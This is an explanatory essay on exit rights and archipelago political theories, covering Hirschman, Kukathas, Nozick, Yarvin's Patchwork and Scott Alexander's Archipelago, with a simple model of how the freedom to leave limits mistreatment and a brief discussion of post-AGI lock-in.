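# Exit Rights and Archipelago Proposals as Protection Against Oppression

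## How a right to leave could set a minimum standard of treatment

An exit right is a guaranteed permission to leave a community, such as a state, church, sect or family, together with a duty on everyone else not to prevent it. Most liberal thinkers accept such a right as one protection among several. A smaller group relies mainly on it, arguing that if people can always leave those who rule them, rulers cannot treat them below a certain standard for long, and nobody has to decide beforehand how people ought to live. The best-known form of the proposal is an archipelago, an order of many self-governing communities with different rules, between which people may move. One community might enforce strict religious observance while its neighbour has no rules about private life.

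The idea is appealing because people disagree deeply about the good life. They differ over religion, sex, property, how to raise children and how much authority anyone should obey, and a protection that depended on their agreement would be delayed indefinitely. They agree much more readily about what is terrible. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, an essay on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), makes this observation about hopes and fears for the world after advanced AI. It describes exit rights as a way to change the task from finding the right values to building structures in which different value systems can coexist.

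Exit rights require less shared morality than most political ideals do, but communities still have to accept the framework, including the rule that members may leave. Someone who believes that the correct values should spread whether or not people consent to them has no reason to accept the framework.

A right to leave would secure a floor, meaning the worst treatment an arrangement allows anyone to suffer. A constitution can set a floor directly by listing things that no government may do, whereas an exit right sets one indirectly, by letting each person decide what is unbearable and leave when it happens. How high the floor is depends on facts about the person, the ruler and the rest of the world, and the right determines very few of them.

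### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, school or party gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting, which he called voice. Economists had concentrated on exit, because competition works through it, and political scientists on voice. Hirschman thought each discipline had overlooked what the other was studying.

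Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that keeps a member from leaving at the first disappointment. It gives voice time to work. It also lets the possibility of exit strengthen voice, since a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave but has so far stayed.

Exit and voice can also undermine each other. Hirschman's opening case was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service and would have complained loudest were the first to switch to lorries. Their departure put little pressure on the managers, because public money covered the railway's losses.

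In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman extended the scheme to governments and found that the hope of restraining them through exit was two centuries old. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that the asylum America offered to the oppressed of all nations would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". His claim was mainly that people who stayed in Europe would be better governed because they or others could leave. Montesquieu had earlier made a similar argument about wealth. Once merchants could move their fortunes abroad by bill of exchange, a written order to pay that travelled more easily than gold, sudden seizures were no longer profitable, and princes had to govern more wisely than they might have wished.

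### A model of the floor

A little arithmetic makes the mechanism easier to inspect. The following model is only an illustration, and nobody can really measure a life on a single scale. Call the value of a person's life inside the community U_in. Call the outside option, the best life that person could actually have elsewhere, U_out. The exit cost, c, is everything the person loses by leaving, including money, family, standing and safety. The person stays as long as

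U_in ≥ U_out − c.

A ruler who wants to keep a person cannot push treatment below a floor of U_out − c, where U_out is the value of the person's outside option and c is what the person loses by leaving. If the outside option is worth 60 and leaving means losing 20, the floor is 40. The person will stay, however unhappily, if treatment falls from 70 to 45, but will leave if it falls to 35.

Now suppose that the foreign destination worth 60 refuses this person entry, and the next best place is worth 25. The person would still lose 20 by leaving, so the floor drops to 5. The ruler can now treat them far worse without losing them, even though nothing has changed inside the community and the ruler has broken no rule and obstructed nobody.

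| Situation | Outside option | Exit cost | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred destination admits the person | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Preferred destination refuses, next best is worth 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Even odds of admission, known only after leaving | 42.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Life everywhere else worsens by 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The ruler raises the cost of leaving to 50 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The third row averages the two destinations, which is appropriate only for a person who is indifferent to risk. Most people with a family to move are averse to risk, so their floor would be even lower.

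The last row matters most for the design of an exit right. A ruler who is losing people can respond by treating them better or by making it more difficult to leave, and the second is often easier. An exit right in effect limits how far anyone may raise c, but it does not by itself raise U_out.

The floor also differs from person to person. A young nurse with savings and a second language might have an outside option of 80 and an exit cost of 10, which gives a floor of 70. An old farmer who speaks only the local language and cannot sell the land might have an outside option of 30 and an exit cost of 40. The farmer's floor is then minus 10, so the threat of leaving protects against almost nothing. Hirschman makes the same point about "voting with one's feet" in modern societies, where differences in income and wealth make some people more able to leave than others. Racial discrimination made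 this inequality worse in American cities, and Hirschman blamed unequal access to exit for the ghettos and the partial ruin of the cities.

A nurse who could easily move elsewhere can help protect a farmer with fewer options, but how much depends on whether the ruler can treat them differently. If the same laws and police serve both, a ruler who wants to keep nurses has to keep conditions tolerable for farmers too. A ruler who can tailor treatment to each person will treat each only as well as their own prospects elsewhere require.

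The floor also depends on conditions elsewhere, so it gives no protection against a general decline. Suppose there are only two communities, each offering its members a life worth 60, and anyone who moves gets the value of life in the other community minus 20. Each ruler wants to keep the present members while giving them as little as possible. The first ruler can cut treatment to 40 without losing anyone. Members of the second community would then get only 20 by leaving, so their ruler can cut treatment to 20. The first ruler can then cut to zero, and the decline can continue in this way without anyone leaving, even though everyone remains free to do so.

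Two things could stop treatment from getting steadily worse. One community might treat people decently for its own reasons, which would keep a decent alternative available to everyone else. Or a ruler might want to attract newcomers as well as keep existing members, and compete for them. But if moving makes a person 20 points worse off, a community has to be more than 20 points better than its neighbour before anyone moves, so this competition is weak wherever leaving is hard. Making exit easier raises the minimum standard directly and also gives rulers a reason to offer small improvements.

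### Restraint and rescue

This argument assumes that the ruler wants to keep people. If a member's presence is worth 10 to the ruler in taxes, labour or prestige, but raising the member's treatment from 5 to 40 would leave the ruler 25 worse off, the ruler does better to mistreat the member and let them leave. The railway managers were in roughly this position.

Some rulers welcome departures. Hirschman suggests that when a member leaves a small band after a quarrel, the usual response among those who remain is probably "good riddance". Authoritarian governments have often been glad to see their critics leave too. Emigration by dissenters strengthens such a regime in the short run, and many regimes have gone further and deported their opponents.

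An exit right can still greatly help the people who leave these places. Someone who escapes treatment worth 5 for a life worth 60, and loses 20 by moving, ends up at 40 whatever the ruler thinks. This rescue differs from the restraint that Turgot hoped for, in which rulers treat people better to keep them from leaving. Rescue helps only those who actually leave, and perhaps the children they take along, while restraint can also protect people who could not have left. Rescuing some members can even leave the others less protected, because if the boldest and most employable escape, those who stay lose the people most likely to speak up for them.

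Arguments for exit rights often fail to distinguish rescue, where people escape bad treatment by leaving, from restraint, where a ruler treats people better because they might leave. The flight of thousands of people from a country is good evidence of rescue but poor evidence of restraint, since a ruler restrained by the threat of departure would have had fewer refugees. Historical evidence, rather than the model, is needed to determine whether rulers have responded as Turgot expected.

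The threat of exit also leads rulers to protect whatever they fear losing, which may be money, as in Montesquieu's example, rather than people in danger. Hirschman observed that by the 1970s, capital often fled countries whose governments planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. The threat of exit can therefore discourage fair taxes as well as theft by a prince.

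### When is someone free to leave?

The argument so far depends on U_out and c, and the main philosophical dispute about exit is over how much they should count. Formal exit means that leaving is allowed and nobody physically prevents it, however much the person would lose by going. Effective exit also requires that the person knows of alternatives, can judge them, can afford to leave, and will be admitted somewhere tolerable.

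The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends the formal standard, under which a person who stays in an association is free as long as nobody physically restrains them, however hard it is to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* gives the example of a wife who is extremely poor, terrified of the outside world, and psychologically tormented by her husband. By the formal standard, she is still free to leave. Many philosophers therefore want a stronger test, such as William Galston's four conditions for a meaningful exit.

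In the model, a formal right of exit forbids raising the exit cost, c, by force but allows every other way of raising it. The wife's exit cost might be 20 or 200. At 200, her floor is below any treatment her husband is likely to give her, so her freedom to leave gives him no reason to behave better. Anyone who wants an exit right to guarantee a minimum standard of treatment therefore has to care about effective exit as well as formal exit. This does not refute Kukathas, who is making a claim about what freedom is and when outsiders may interfere.

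People decide whether to leave based on what they believe about life elsewhere. A ruler who controls the schools and the news can also make them accept worse treatment by changing those beliefs, without restricting the border or confiscating anyone's savings. If life elsewhere is worth 60 but members think it is worth 30, they will put up with treatment as low as 10.

A formal right to leave may give workers little protection when their alternatives are bad enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who must choose between awful work and starvation has no meaningful option to exit. An employer can let such a worker resign at any time and still offer conditions barely better than starvation.

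### The right to leave in international law

International human rights documents already formally recognize a right to leave a country. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their country. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the freedom to leave binding on states that have joined the treaty. These states may restrict it only by law, and only when they have to for the sake of national security, public order, health, morals or other people's rights.

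*General Comment No. 27* (1999), issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, says that a government may not make departure depend on the traveller's purpose or intended time abroad. The right to leave covers permanent emigration, and it includes a right to a passport, since hardly anyone can cross a border without papers. Any restriction must be the least intrusive one that would achieve its aim. For instance, a state may not hold someone back merely because that person knows state secrets.

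The Committee also listed obstacles that governments use, which raise c. Officials charge passport fees far above the cost of the service, demand a deposit against the traveller's return, or stop families from travelling together. They ask for supporting statements from an employer or relatives. Some applicants lose their jobs or have their children expelled from school. Much of this would pass a test that prohibited only physical restraint, so in this respect the treaty standard is closer to effective exit than Kukathas's standard. The treaty also requires states to protect freedom of movement from private interference. The Committee's example is a woman whose choice of where to live depends on a relative's decision.

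The law provides no right to enter another country that matches the right to leave one's own. Article 12 protects a person's right to enter their own country. Admission to any other country is largely a matter for domestic law, and the UN Human Rights Committee says that a person's choice of destination is subject to that state's agreement. Asylum is the main exception, though a partial one. The Universal Declaration recognises a right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution, and refugee law forbids states to send refugees back into certain kinds of danger. Neither helps a person who finds life at home unbearable but faces no persecution.

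A person can have a full right to leave any country and still have nowhere to go (the second row of the table). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can opt out of states altogether, so a person who leaves one jurisdiction needs another to take them in. Governments usually admit only people they find attractive enough or in great enough need. Controls on entry can also obstruct departure. Many governments penalise airlines that bring in passengers without the right documents, so airlines turn those passengers away at check-in, before they can leave. The Committee asks states to report such penalties where they affect the right to leave another country.

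Inside a single state, the right to leave one place comes with a right to enter another. Anyone lawfully present may move anywhere in the territory, and the provinces of a federation generally may not keep them out. Because a federation has a government above its provinces, it comes closer than the world at large to what an archipelago needs. Robert Nozick and Scott Alexander, two of the best-known proponents of such schemes, accordingly include a limited common authority. The federal model has a difficulty, though, because communities that want to live by unusual rules often want to choose who joins them. The Committee accepts that a state may sometimes limit settlement in areas where indigenous or minority communities live. Each such limit protects one community's way of life but leaves other people with one fewer place to go.

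### Why advanced AI raises the stakes

Interest in these old questions has revived among people who think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do. They worry partly about timing. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a dangerous window in which AI capabilities are advancing quickly, coordinating institutions are incomplete and power is "up for grabs". During that window, a few governments or companies might settle political arrangements for everyone, and then have the means to keep them in place for a very long time. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, meaning that values or institutions become practically impossible to change.

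So far, oppressive rulers have died, their successors have quarreled, and there has usually been some other country, however hard to reach, where life was better. In the model's terms, U_out recovers sooner or later. Under lock-in it might not, and a floor of 5 would then be the floor for every later generation too. That possibility makes it attractive to guarantee a way out early, before anyone knows which values will prevail. The same essay adds that the guarantee would have to keep exit meaningful even when the party trying to prevent it is vastly more capable than the person trying to leave.

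## The view that freedom to leave is enough without a common authority

Kukathas's formal standard for being free to leave is part of the wider theory he set out in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He thinks a right to leave is enough, and he wants no higher authority with the job of improving the communities. This separates his archipelago from Robert Nozick's similar scheme, which he has criticised elsewhere.

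*The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), a sympathetic libertarian review in *Mises Review*, explains that Kukathas thinks a state has no business promoting any set of values. Political philosophers commonly ask which values a good state should promote, whereas he asks how people who will go on disagreeing can live side by side.

### From conscience to the archipelago

The argument begins with conscience. People do not always obey their conscience, but they think it ought to guide them, and acting against it causes an anguish that some have chosen death to avoid. Forcing people to live in a way they cannot in good conscience accept therefore does them a grave wrong. Kukathas holds that this is true even when their conscience is mistaken.

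Few people can follow their conscience on their own. A monk needs a monastery and an observant family needs a congregation, so liberty of conscience leads to freedom of association. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a partly sympathetic review of the book, points out that freedom of association is useful even to people who don't value freedom, since it lets them live together by beliefs they never chose.

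For Kukathas, an association may make its own rules and enforce them on its members, and this authority is legitimate because members may leave. According to *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat 2021), freedom to leave follows from freedom to associate in his theory and is backed by a ban on slavery and physical coercion. Communities must also tolerate one another. Beyond that, they owe their members nothing in particular, so they need not provide equality or an education.

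The last step in the argument is that no outside authority is entitled to make illiberal groups liberal. If a state orders a religious group to stop confining women to the home, it forces believers to act against their consciences, which is the wrong the argument started from. The whole society is still liberal in Kukathas's sense, because people may form islands and move between them, whatever life on each island is like.

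Kukathas concedes that female genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women could go on in such a society, and that children would be at the mercy of their groups. His argument begins by protecting individuals and ends by protecting groups, including from their own dissenting members. It connects the two by claiming that a member who stays has accepted the group's authority. That claim is only as strong as the member's freedom to leave, so nearly everything in the theory depends on Kukathas's minimal requirements for that freedom.

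### Why a high exit cost does not count

Kukathas requires very little for a person to count as free to leave. He accepts that they may lose a great deal by leaving, but insists that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", because they can still decide whether to accept the loss. He gives the example of an employer who raises a worker's wages to keep them. The worker now has more to lose by resigning, but it would be absurd to accuse the employer of taking away the freedom to resign.

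The example shows that making it harder for someone to leave is not always wrong. But it is a favorable case, because the employer makes staying better, whereas a sect that keeps its daughters illiterate makes leaving worse. Only the worker benefits, though the worker and the daughter may be equally unlikely to leave.

Kukathas goes further with the case of Fatima, a village woman whose role is to be a wife and mother. She accepts that life and does not want another. Nobody would stop her from leaving, although she may not know that she could. Kukathas counts her as free because she has not rejected the life she has, and he thinks a person can be free without ever having chosen.

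Many liberals would say that Fatima lacks autonomy, which the philosopher Will Kymlicka, Kukathas's main opponent in the book, defines as the freedom to assess and perhaps revise one's ends. Kymlicka thinks a liberal state should secure autonomy, for instance by making sure that girls in a strict sect learn about other ways to live. Kukathas replies with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little beyond his own locality and could not easily evaluate his beliefs. The fisherman is also comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in being shielded from challenges to his view of the world. A state that required him to examine that view would be imposing a value he does not hold.

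The example of the fisherman is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unexamined life is worthless. It is less useful for policy because the fisherman is content. A school could teach his children about other lives without obliging them to want one, and the example gives no guidance about a neighbour who is equally ignorant of other lives but miserable.

### The fear of a central corrector

Critics have warned that such an order could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas himself quotes. He replies that states have a long record of failed attempts to reform minorities. He also thinks that in a society whose members disagree about ethics, liberals should be averse to letting the state decide what is morally right. Kukathas predicts that pursuing national unity "will always produce dissent", which then encourages the suppression of people who do not fit (quoted in Kavalski 2005,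 *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago*).

A made-up example shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose each authority has a one in ten chance of being oppressive, whatever its size. Among a hundred independent communities of equal population, about ten will be oppressive, and their members can try the other ninety or so. A single authority over all hundred has a one in ten chance of oppressing everybody. The expected number of victims is the same, but victims of the single authority have nowhere else to go.

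The comparison assumes that small authorities are no more likely to oppress than large ones, which is doubtful. A closed sect has no newspapers or opposition parties, and often no independent courts. The comparison also assumes that a central authority must run people's lives, when it might only forbid the worst abuses. Legal segregation in the American South outlasted decades of Black emigration, and ended after federal courts and Congress acted against it. Policy's reviewer concludes that failed interventions are a reason for caution but do not show that intervention is never justified. The reviewer wants the state to ensure that everyone is educated and could earn a living elsewhere, and would let it intervene when parents refuse a child medical care.

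### Hofer v. Hofer

A Canadian lawsuit provides a test of the claim about cost. The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm together in colonies and hold all property in common. In the 1960s the Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled several men who had adopted the teachings of another church. The men sued for a share of the colony's assets, which their labour had helped to build.

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give former members of a Hutterite colony a share of its assets. Partners who leave a business can usually withdraw a stake, but the court regarded the colony as an arm of the church, not a partnership, and held that its members had no claim to its profits. The Federal Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to tax law in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), holding that Hutterites owed income tax on the subsistence the colony gave them but not on a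 proportional share of its profits.

Kymlicka used the case against Kukathas in their 1992 debate on minority rights in *Political Theory*. A Hutterite who changes his religion loses his home, his work and everything he has helped to earn, and he enters a society for which the colony has barely prepared him. Kymlicka thought a liberal should side with Justice Pigeon, who dissented. Pigeon held that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church may not make rules that in effect take this freedom away from its members.

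One answer, from Kukathas's position on cost, is that a man may still choose to leave with nothing, even though doing so is very hard. Kukathas's writing on separation gives a better answer. When dissenters and the majority both appeal to conscience, he thinks they should part, but the terms of the separation "cannot be settled as a matter of fundamental right", because the two sides disagree about what is right. Hutterites hold common ownership as an article of faith. A court that ordered a payout would be treating their colony as if its members owned private shares in it, and a few such orders might force the colony to sell its land.

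That is a serious objection to giving each leaver a full share, but a weaker one to a smaller award, such as enough to live on for a year while looking for work. The court's refusal was not neutral either, because it left the farm with one party, whose possession the state would protect against the other. An archipelago without a common authority would still need someone to decide who owns the farm when its members disagree.

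The men in *Hofer* had also not asked to leave. They changed their beliefs and the colony expelled them, as Kukathas's theory allows any association to do. A right to leave gave them nothing they wanted, since they were already free to go.

### Whether the theory protects conscience

Kymlicka criticizes Kukathas by appealing to a value that Kukathas rejects. Baccarini and Perhat agree with Kukathas that conscience deserves strong protection but argue that his archipelago fails to provide it.

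One objection replaces the contented Fatima with a woman called Meliha, who lives in a closed community where her husband and tradition decide everything beyond what to cook and when to clean. She finds its morality outrageous. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she stays because the community has misled her into thinking there is no other way to live. By the formal standard she is free, yet she lives in a way that she cannot in good conscience accept, which the theory was supposed to prevent.

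Telling Meliha about the alternatives would not be enough. In a second version of the story, she knows of better communities, but the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived it she would have no skills for life outside. Baccarini and Perhat accept that every choice has drawbacks, but they object that the community's own practices have made all of Meliha's prospects outside miserable. Susan Moller Okin raised a related objection about women's unequal ability to leave, and Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013).

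Even Fatima's contentment may prove less than Kukathas supposes. Baccarini and Perhat imagine Meghan, a judge who convicts a defendant on her best judgment after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She is satisfied with her verdict, but it reflects the agency's purposes more than her conscience. If that is right, a person who has heard only what her elders want her to hear may likewise be content with a life that reflects their purposes more than her conscience.

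Kukathas replies that honouring conscience must include honouring people who reject freedom of conscience as a value. The elders have consciences too, and theirs may tell them to keep the group together. Baccarini and Perhat answer that the elders are then claiming a right over how other people live. They also ask why, if conscience entitles the elders to withhold schooling, it would not entitle them to physically stop members from leaving, or to attack a neighbouring community whose habits they consider sinful.

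A defender could say that physical force is the right place to draw the line because outsiders can see it. It is far harder to determine whether a school has left someone able to judge her own life, and whoever determines this gains power over schools, sermons and upbringing. This is a decent argument, but it is about the danger of enforcers rather than about conscience. Baccarini and Perhat still seem to be right that a concern for conscience does not by itself lead to the formal standard, and that in Meliha's case it counts against that standard.

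Baccarini and Perhat prefer a constitutional liberal state that guarantees everyone education and information and then leaves people alone, even if they choose a life like Fatima's. They admit that some traditional believers could not live entirely by their consciences in such a state. They aim to protect conscience fairly and think nobody can protect it fully.

Baccarini and Perhat also consider a compromise by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, whose archipelago would require even theocracies to educate the young to make an informed choice and to equip them to leave safely. But the leaders of a theocracy know that such schooling may reduce their membership, so they have every reason to abandon it, and Otsuka does not make clear who could legitimately stop them. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a central state must have that power. They grant that constitutional states can also decay, citing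 Hungary and Poland, but argue that such states at least have internal mechanisms for resisting it.

### Patchwork: owners who compete for residents

The American blogger Curtis Yarvin, then writing as Mencius Moldbug, proposed a similar arrangement for quite different reasons in *Patchwork* (2008, reprinted in the anthology *Patchwork, A Reader*). Yarvin despises democracy, and his argument does not rely on conscience. He would replace existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign countries, or "realms". A joint-stock company would own each realm and govern it without regard to residents' opinions, but residents who disliked the result could move. In Hirschman's terms, which Yarvin borrows, they would have exit but no voice.

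Yarvin defends this view by arguing that people flourished in ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914, when political power was divided. He also argues that an owner has reason to govern well, because a realm makes money by making its land valuable, and few people will pay to live somewhere dangerous and badly run. Shareholders appoint a chief executive, whose decisions are final, and replace one who performs poorly.

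Since each realm is sovereign, no higher law can order an owner to let people go. Residents have to rely on the owner's interest in attracting newcomers. Suppose a realm has 1,000 residents who each pay 10 a year. By closing the border, the owner could raise the charge to 15 and collect an extra 5,000, but outsiders would hear of it and stay away. If the open realm would have drawn 800 newcomers paying 10 each, closing the border forfeits 8,000, and the owner does better to leave it open. If it would have drawn only 200, the owner forfeits 2,000 and comes out 3,000 ahead by trapping everyone. Guards would cost something and captives might work less, which would change the break-even point but not the pattern. Profit therefore gives owners much less reason to keep the border open in realms that people are eager to leave, where residents most need the protection, than in realms that people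 are eager to join.

Yarvin gives a partial answer in his account of totalitarian states, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes at length in *Moldbug Sold Out*. Those regimes murdered some of their most productive citizens, and Yarvin blames insecurity. Officials who might lose power tomorrow grab what they can today, whereas a secure owner would look after a valuable asset. That may well give the owner a reason not to kill productive people, but it gives no reason to let them leave, just as a farmer who takes good care of cattle still fences them in. The owner would not even have an incentive to look after people who cost more than they pay, such as the old and the sick.

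The other safeguard is the board of directors. Yarvin proposes that every weapon in a realm should need a cryptographic code to fire, and that the directors should hold a key that overrides the chief executive's. If the executive went mad, the directors could disable the weapons of anyone still loyal to him. They might live abroad so that he could not arrest them. Alexander explains that a realm needs these locks because, unlike Apple, it has no state above it to enforce its rules. The blog post *checked power* (2016) agrees that shareholder control depends entirely on the weapon locks, but doubts that they are practical.

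Even if the locks worked perfectly, they would protect shareholders rather than residents. Directors who answer to shareholders would dismiss an executive who wasted money, but they might also dismiss one who opened a border that was more profitable to keep closed. Residents hold no key, so they would also have no hope of revolt.

That leaves the rival realms, which would like more customers but gain nothing from people who cannot get out. A war to free those people would cost far more than it earned, and trading with the owner who holds them might even be profitable. Yarvin himself warns that realms could merge, come to be dominated by one realm, or "turn evil". Owners could also agree to return each other's runaways. Tens of thousands of owners would struggle to keep such a pact, but a small inland realm may have only six neighbours, and a pact among those six would close every road out.

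## The view that a limited common authority must guarantee exit

Someone with authority over all six neighbours could break their pact and reopen the roads. Robert Nozick and Scott Alexander both want such an authority, and want it to do little else. They agree with Kukathas that communities may live by rules outsiders detest, but unlike him, they would not leave it to the communities to let people leave.

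Nozick made his case in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which he had first presented as a talk in 1969. In the earlier chapters he defends a minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He admits that such a state sounds dull and that few people would fight for it. In the last chapter he tries to make it inspiring by arguing that the minimal state is what remains of utopia once people accept that they want different utopias. Bader and Meadowcroft observe in *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that critics have largely ignored this chapter and focused on his attack on the philosopher John Rawls.

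### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which someone imagines the world they would most like to live in, with whatever people they like, and it comes into being. But every rational creature in that world has the same power, so any of them can imagine a different world and move there at once and without hardship. The inhabitants of that world can do the same.

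Most such worlds would soon empty. A world is stable if everybody stays because nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association" and one that forbids some of its inhabitants to leave an "east-berlin".

No stable association can have an exploiting ruler, although the model contains no rule against exploitation. Suppose a man creates a world in which he is absolute monarch over 99 subjects. The subjects can imagine the same world without him and would be better off there, so they all leave. The same reasoning applies to any number of exploiters. A stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better on their own. A related idea in economics is the core of a game, the set of divisions that no group could improve on for all its members by withdrawing with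 what it owns.

Competition between associations also determines how much each person receives. An association will admit a newcomer only if she is worth at least as much to its members as they give up to have her. Suppose a musician would be worth 30 to each of several associations. If one offers her 10, another can offer 20 and still gain, and the bidding continues towards 30. The associations cannot agree to keep her share low, because she can always imagine one that has not joined the agreement. Nozick concludes that people in a stable association receive their marginal contribution, which is the difference their presence makes to the others. The exception is an association whose members all prefer another principle, such as equal shares. They are unanimous because anyone who disagreed would already have moved to an association of people who shared their view.

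In the earlier model of the floor, c is zero here and U_out is whatever the best lasting association would offer. A person's floor therefore depends on what they can offer others. The musician's floor is high, but a chronically ill man who needs a lot of care might find that no association gains by admitting him. Nozick's account makes this problem a little less severe, because living among other people can benefit a person greatly while hardly burdening the others, and members can always make gifts. But even perfect freedom to leave doesn't protect people whom no other association wants to admit.

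Nozick acknowledges that a creator in his model could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be the creator's slaves and so would never leave. He therefore forbids imagining people in a way that, as far as the creator knows, guarantees they will want to live in the creator's world. By adopting this rule, Nozick assumes away the difficulty that Baccarini and Perhat raised about Fatima, whose community may have shaped what she wants.

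He has also not shown that stable associations of any size exist. If a community of n people produced n² and shared it equally, each member would get n. Everyone would then prefer a larger community to their own, and the process would never settle.

### When moving has a cost

Nozick calls the real-world version of his model the framework. It is a society with a wide range of communities. People may join a community if its members accept them, leave it if they wish, and reshape it. He lists the ways it falls short of the model. People cannot create companions at will, so the community someone wants may never attract enough members. Communities affect each other, so they need defences and a way to settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes effort and money. Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

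In *The framework for utopia*, Ralf Bader explains why the cost of moving seriously weakens the argument. In the imaginary worlds, people stay only if there is nowhere they would rather be. On Earth, they may stay because moving is expensive or because guards stop them, so a community may look stable although many of its members would prefer another. Bader concludes that stability is a sign of utopia only when nobody faces coercion and moving costs nothing.

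The same problem affects Nozick's argument about how to discover good societies. Nozick thinks people are far too complicated for anyone to design the best society and then build it, and he asks readers to picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He prefers a filter, which starts with many candidates and removes the failures. Monks, libertines, communists and capitalists may all found communities, and other people try them out and leave or alter the ones they dislike. Some communities empty, others split, and outsiders copy the most successful. People don't have to know what the ideal society is, only to recognise what they cannot stand. Their standards can rise as the surviving communities improve, and they can return to a discarded idea when circumstances change.

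This filter removes a bad community only if its members can leave. A sect that keeps its members from learning about the outside world and owns everything they use may last as long as a happy village, or longer. Unless someone ensures that people can leave, the filter will favour communities that are hard to leave as well as ones that are good to live in.

### What Nozick's authority may do

In Nozick's proposal, the central authority enforces each person's right to leave, prevents communities from invading or robbing one another, and settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully themselves. Within those limits, communities may be as illiberal as they like. They may ban books and regulate sex, and a small communist settlement may make members choose between keeping their own earnings and staying.

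Nozick expects almost everyone with a vision of the good society to accept this arrangement, because they believe good and rational people would eventually choose their vision freely. He makes an exception for "imperialistic" utopians, who would force their pattern on others. Bader replies that even they can live by their own principles within the framework, which only stops them from imposing those principles on outsiders. That is true, but it will not satisfy people whose main principle is that outsiders must be saved.

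The right to leave is hard to define. Nozick asks whether people may leave if their community paid to educate them and they agreed to use their skills at home, if they would leave a family behind, or if they face punishment for an offence. He also asks what they may take with them, which was the question in *Hofer*. He answers none of these questions, saying only that the principles will be complicated. He thinks children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but recognises that their own community may not want them to know about a sexually free one a hundred miles away.

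Nozick also recognizes that telling people to leave a community is harsher than telling them not to join it, since a community may change after someone has settled there. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought the existence of America excused the practices of Czarist Russia. His remedy is for people joining a community to insist on a contract that compensates them if it later departs from an agreed structure. They could use the compensation to pay for leaving. This is sensible for adults who join something new, but most members of a traditional community are born into it and never negotiate terms.

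Contracts can also take away the right to leave. Nozick believes that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, and he accepts that people may contract their way out of the framework altogether. Bader finds a conflict between two parts of Nozick's book. Suppose a woman promises to stay in a community for twenty years and wants to leave after three. Under Nozick's theory of rights, the community may force her to stay, and this does not count as coercion, but his argument about utopia implies that the framework should prevent it. The argument about utopia is the better guide for anyone who wants exit to protect people against terrible treatment, because a right that people can sign away at nineteen protects least those who were easiest to pressure.

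The argument about utopia has a different weakness. Bader points out that if all that matters is that nobody wants to leave, a ruler could achieve this by brainwashing or killing the discontented. The authority would need a further principle to forbid both.

Finally, an authority strong enough to open borders would itself need restraining. Nozick sets this problem aside, saying that he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

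### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander fills in many of the details that Nozick leaves out. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reproduced on the site Slate Star Codex Abridged, begins with a difficulty in the liberal principle that people may do as they please unless they harm others. A cigarette advertisement harms people indirectly by making smoking seem normal, but once indirect harms count, everyone can describe their opponents' way of life as harmful and demand a ban. Alexander's solution is to let people who want strict rules live together under those rules and leave everyone else alone.

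Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself there. Most of the new communities write a charter and admit people who agree with it. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, to deal with the problems that follow. His main example is a girl, called Ruth here, whose parents helped to found Christiantopia, a conservative Christian community, and who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian.

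Ruth grows up without outside films or television. UniGov supports her parents' choice, because each community decides how much information it receives from the others, and nobody may broadcast to a community against its wishes. The rule lets the founders keep the way of life they came for, but Ruth might never hear of a community where she would fit in. UniGov therefore requires every child to attend a class about the other communities, taught by its own representative. Children also get what Alexander calls a basic "non-brainwashed" view of the world and directions to the nearest official who can help them leave. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing as well. Alexander admits that this is not a perfect solution, and a class may do little to counter the rest of a child's upbringing.

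When Ruth decides to leave Christiantopia, she walks to a UniGov embassy and asks for a ticket. The ticket is free, which matters because she has no money of her own, and the next day she flies to Lesbiantopia, a lesbian separatist community. If anyone in Christiantopia uses the slightest coercion to keep her, such as her father trying to lock her in or the elders threatening her family, UniGov burns the city and salts its fields.

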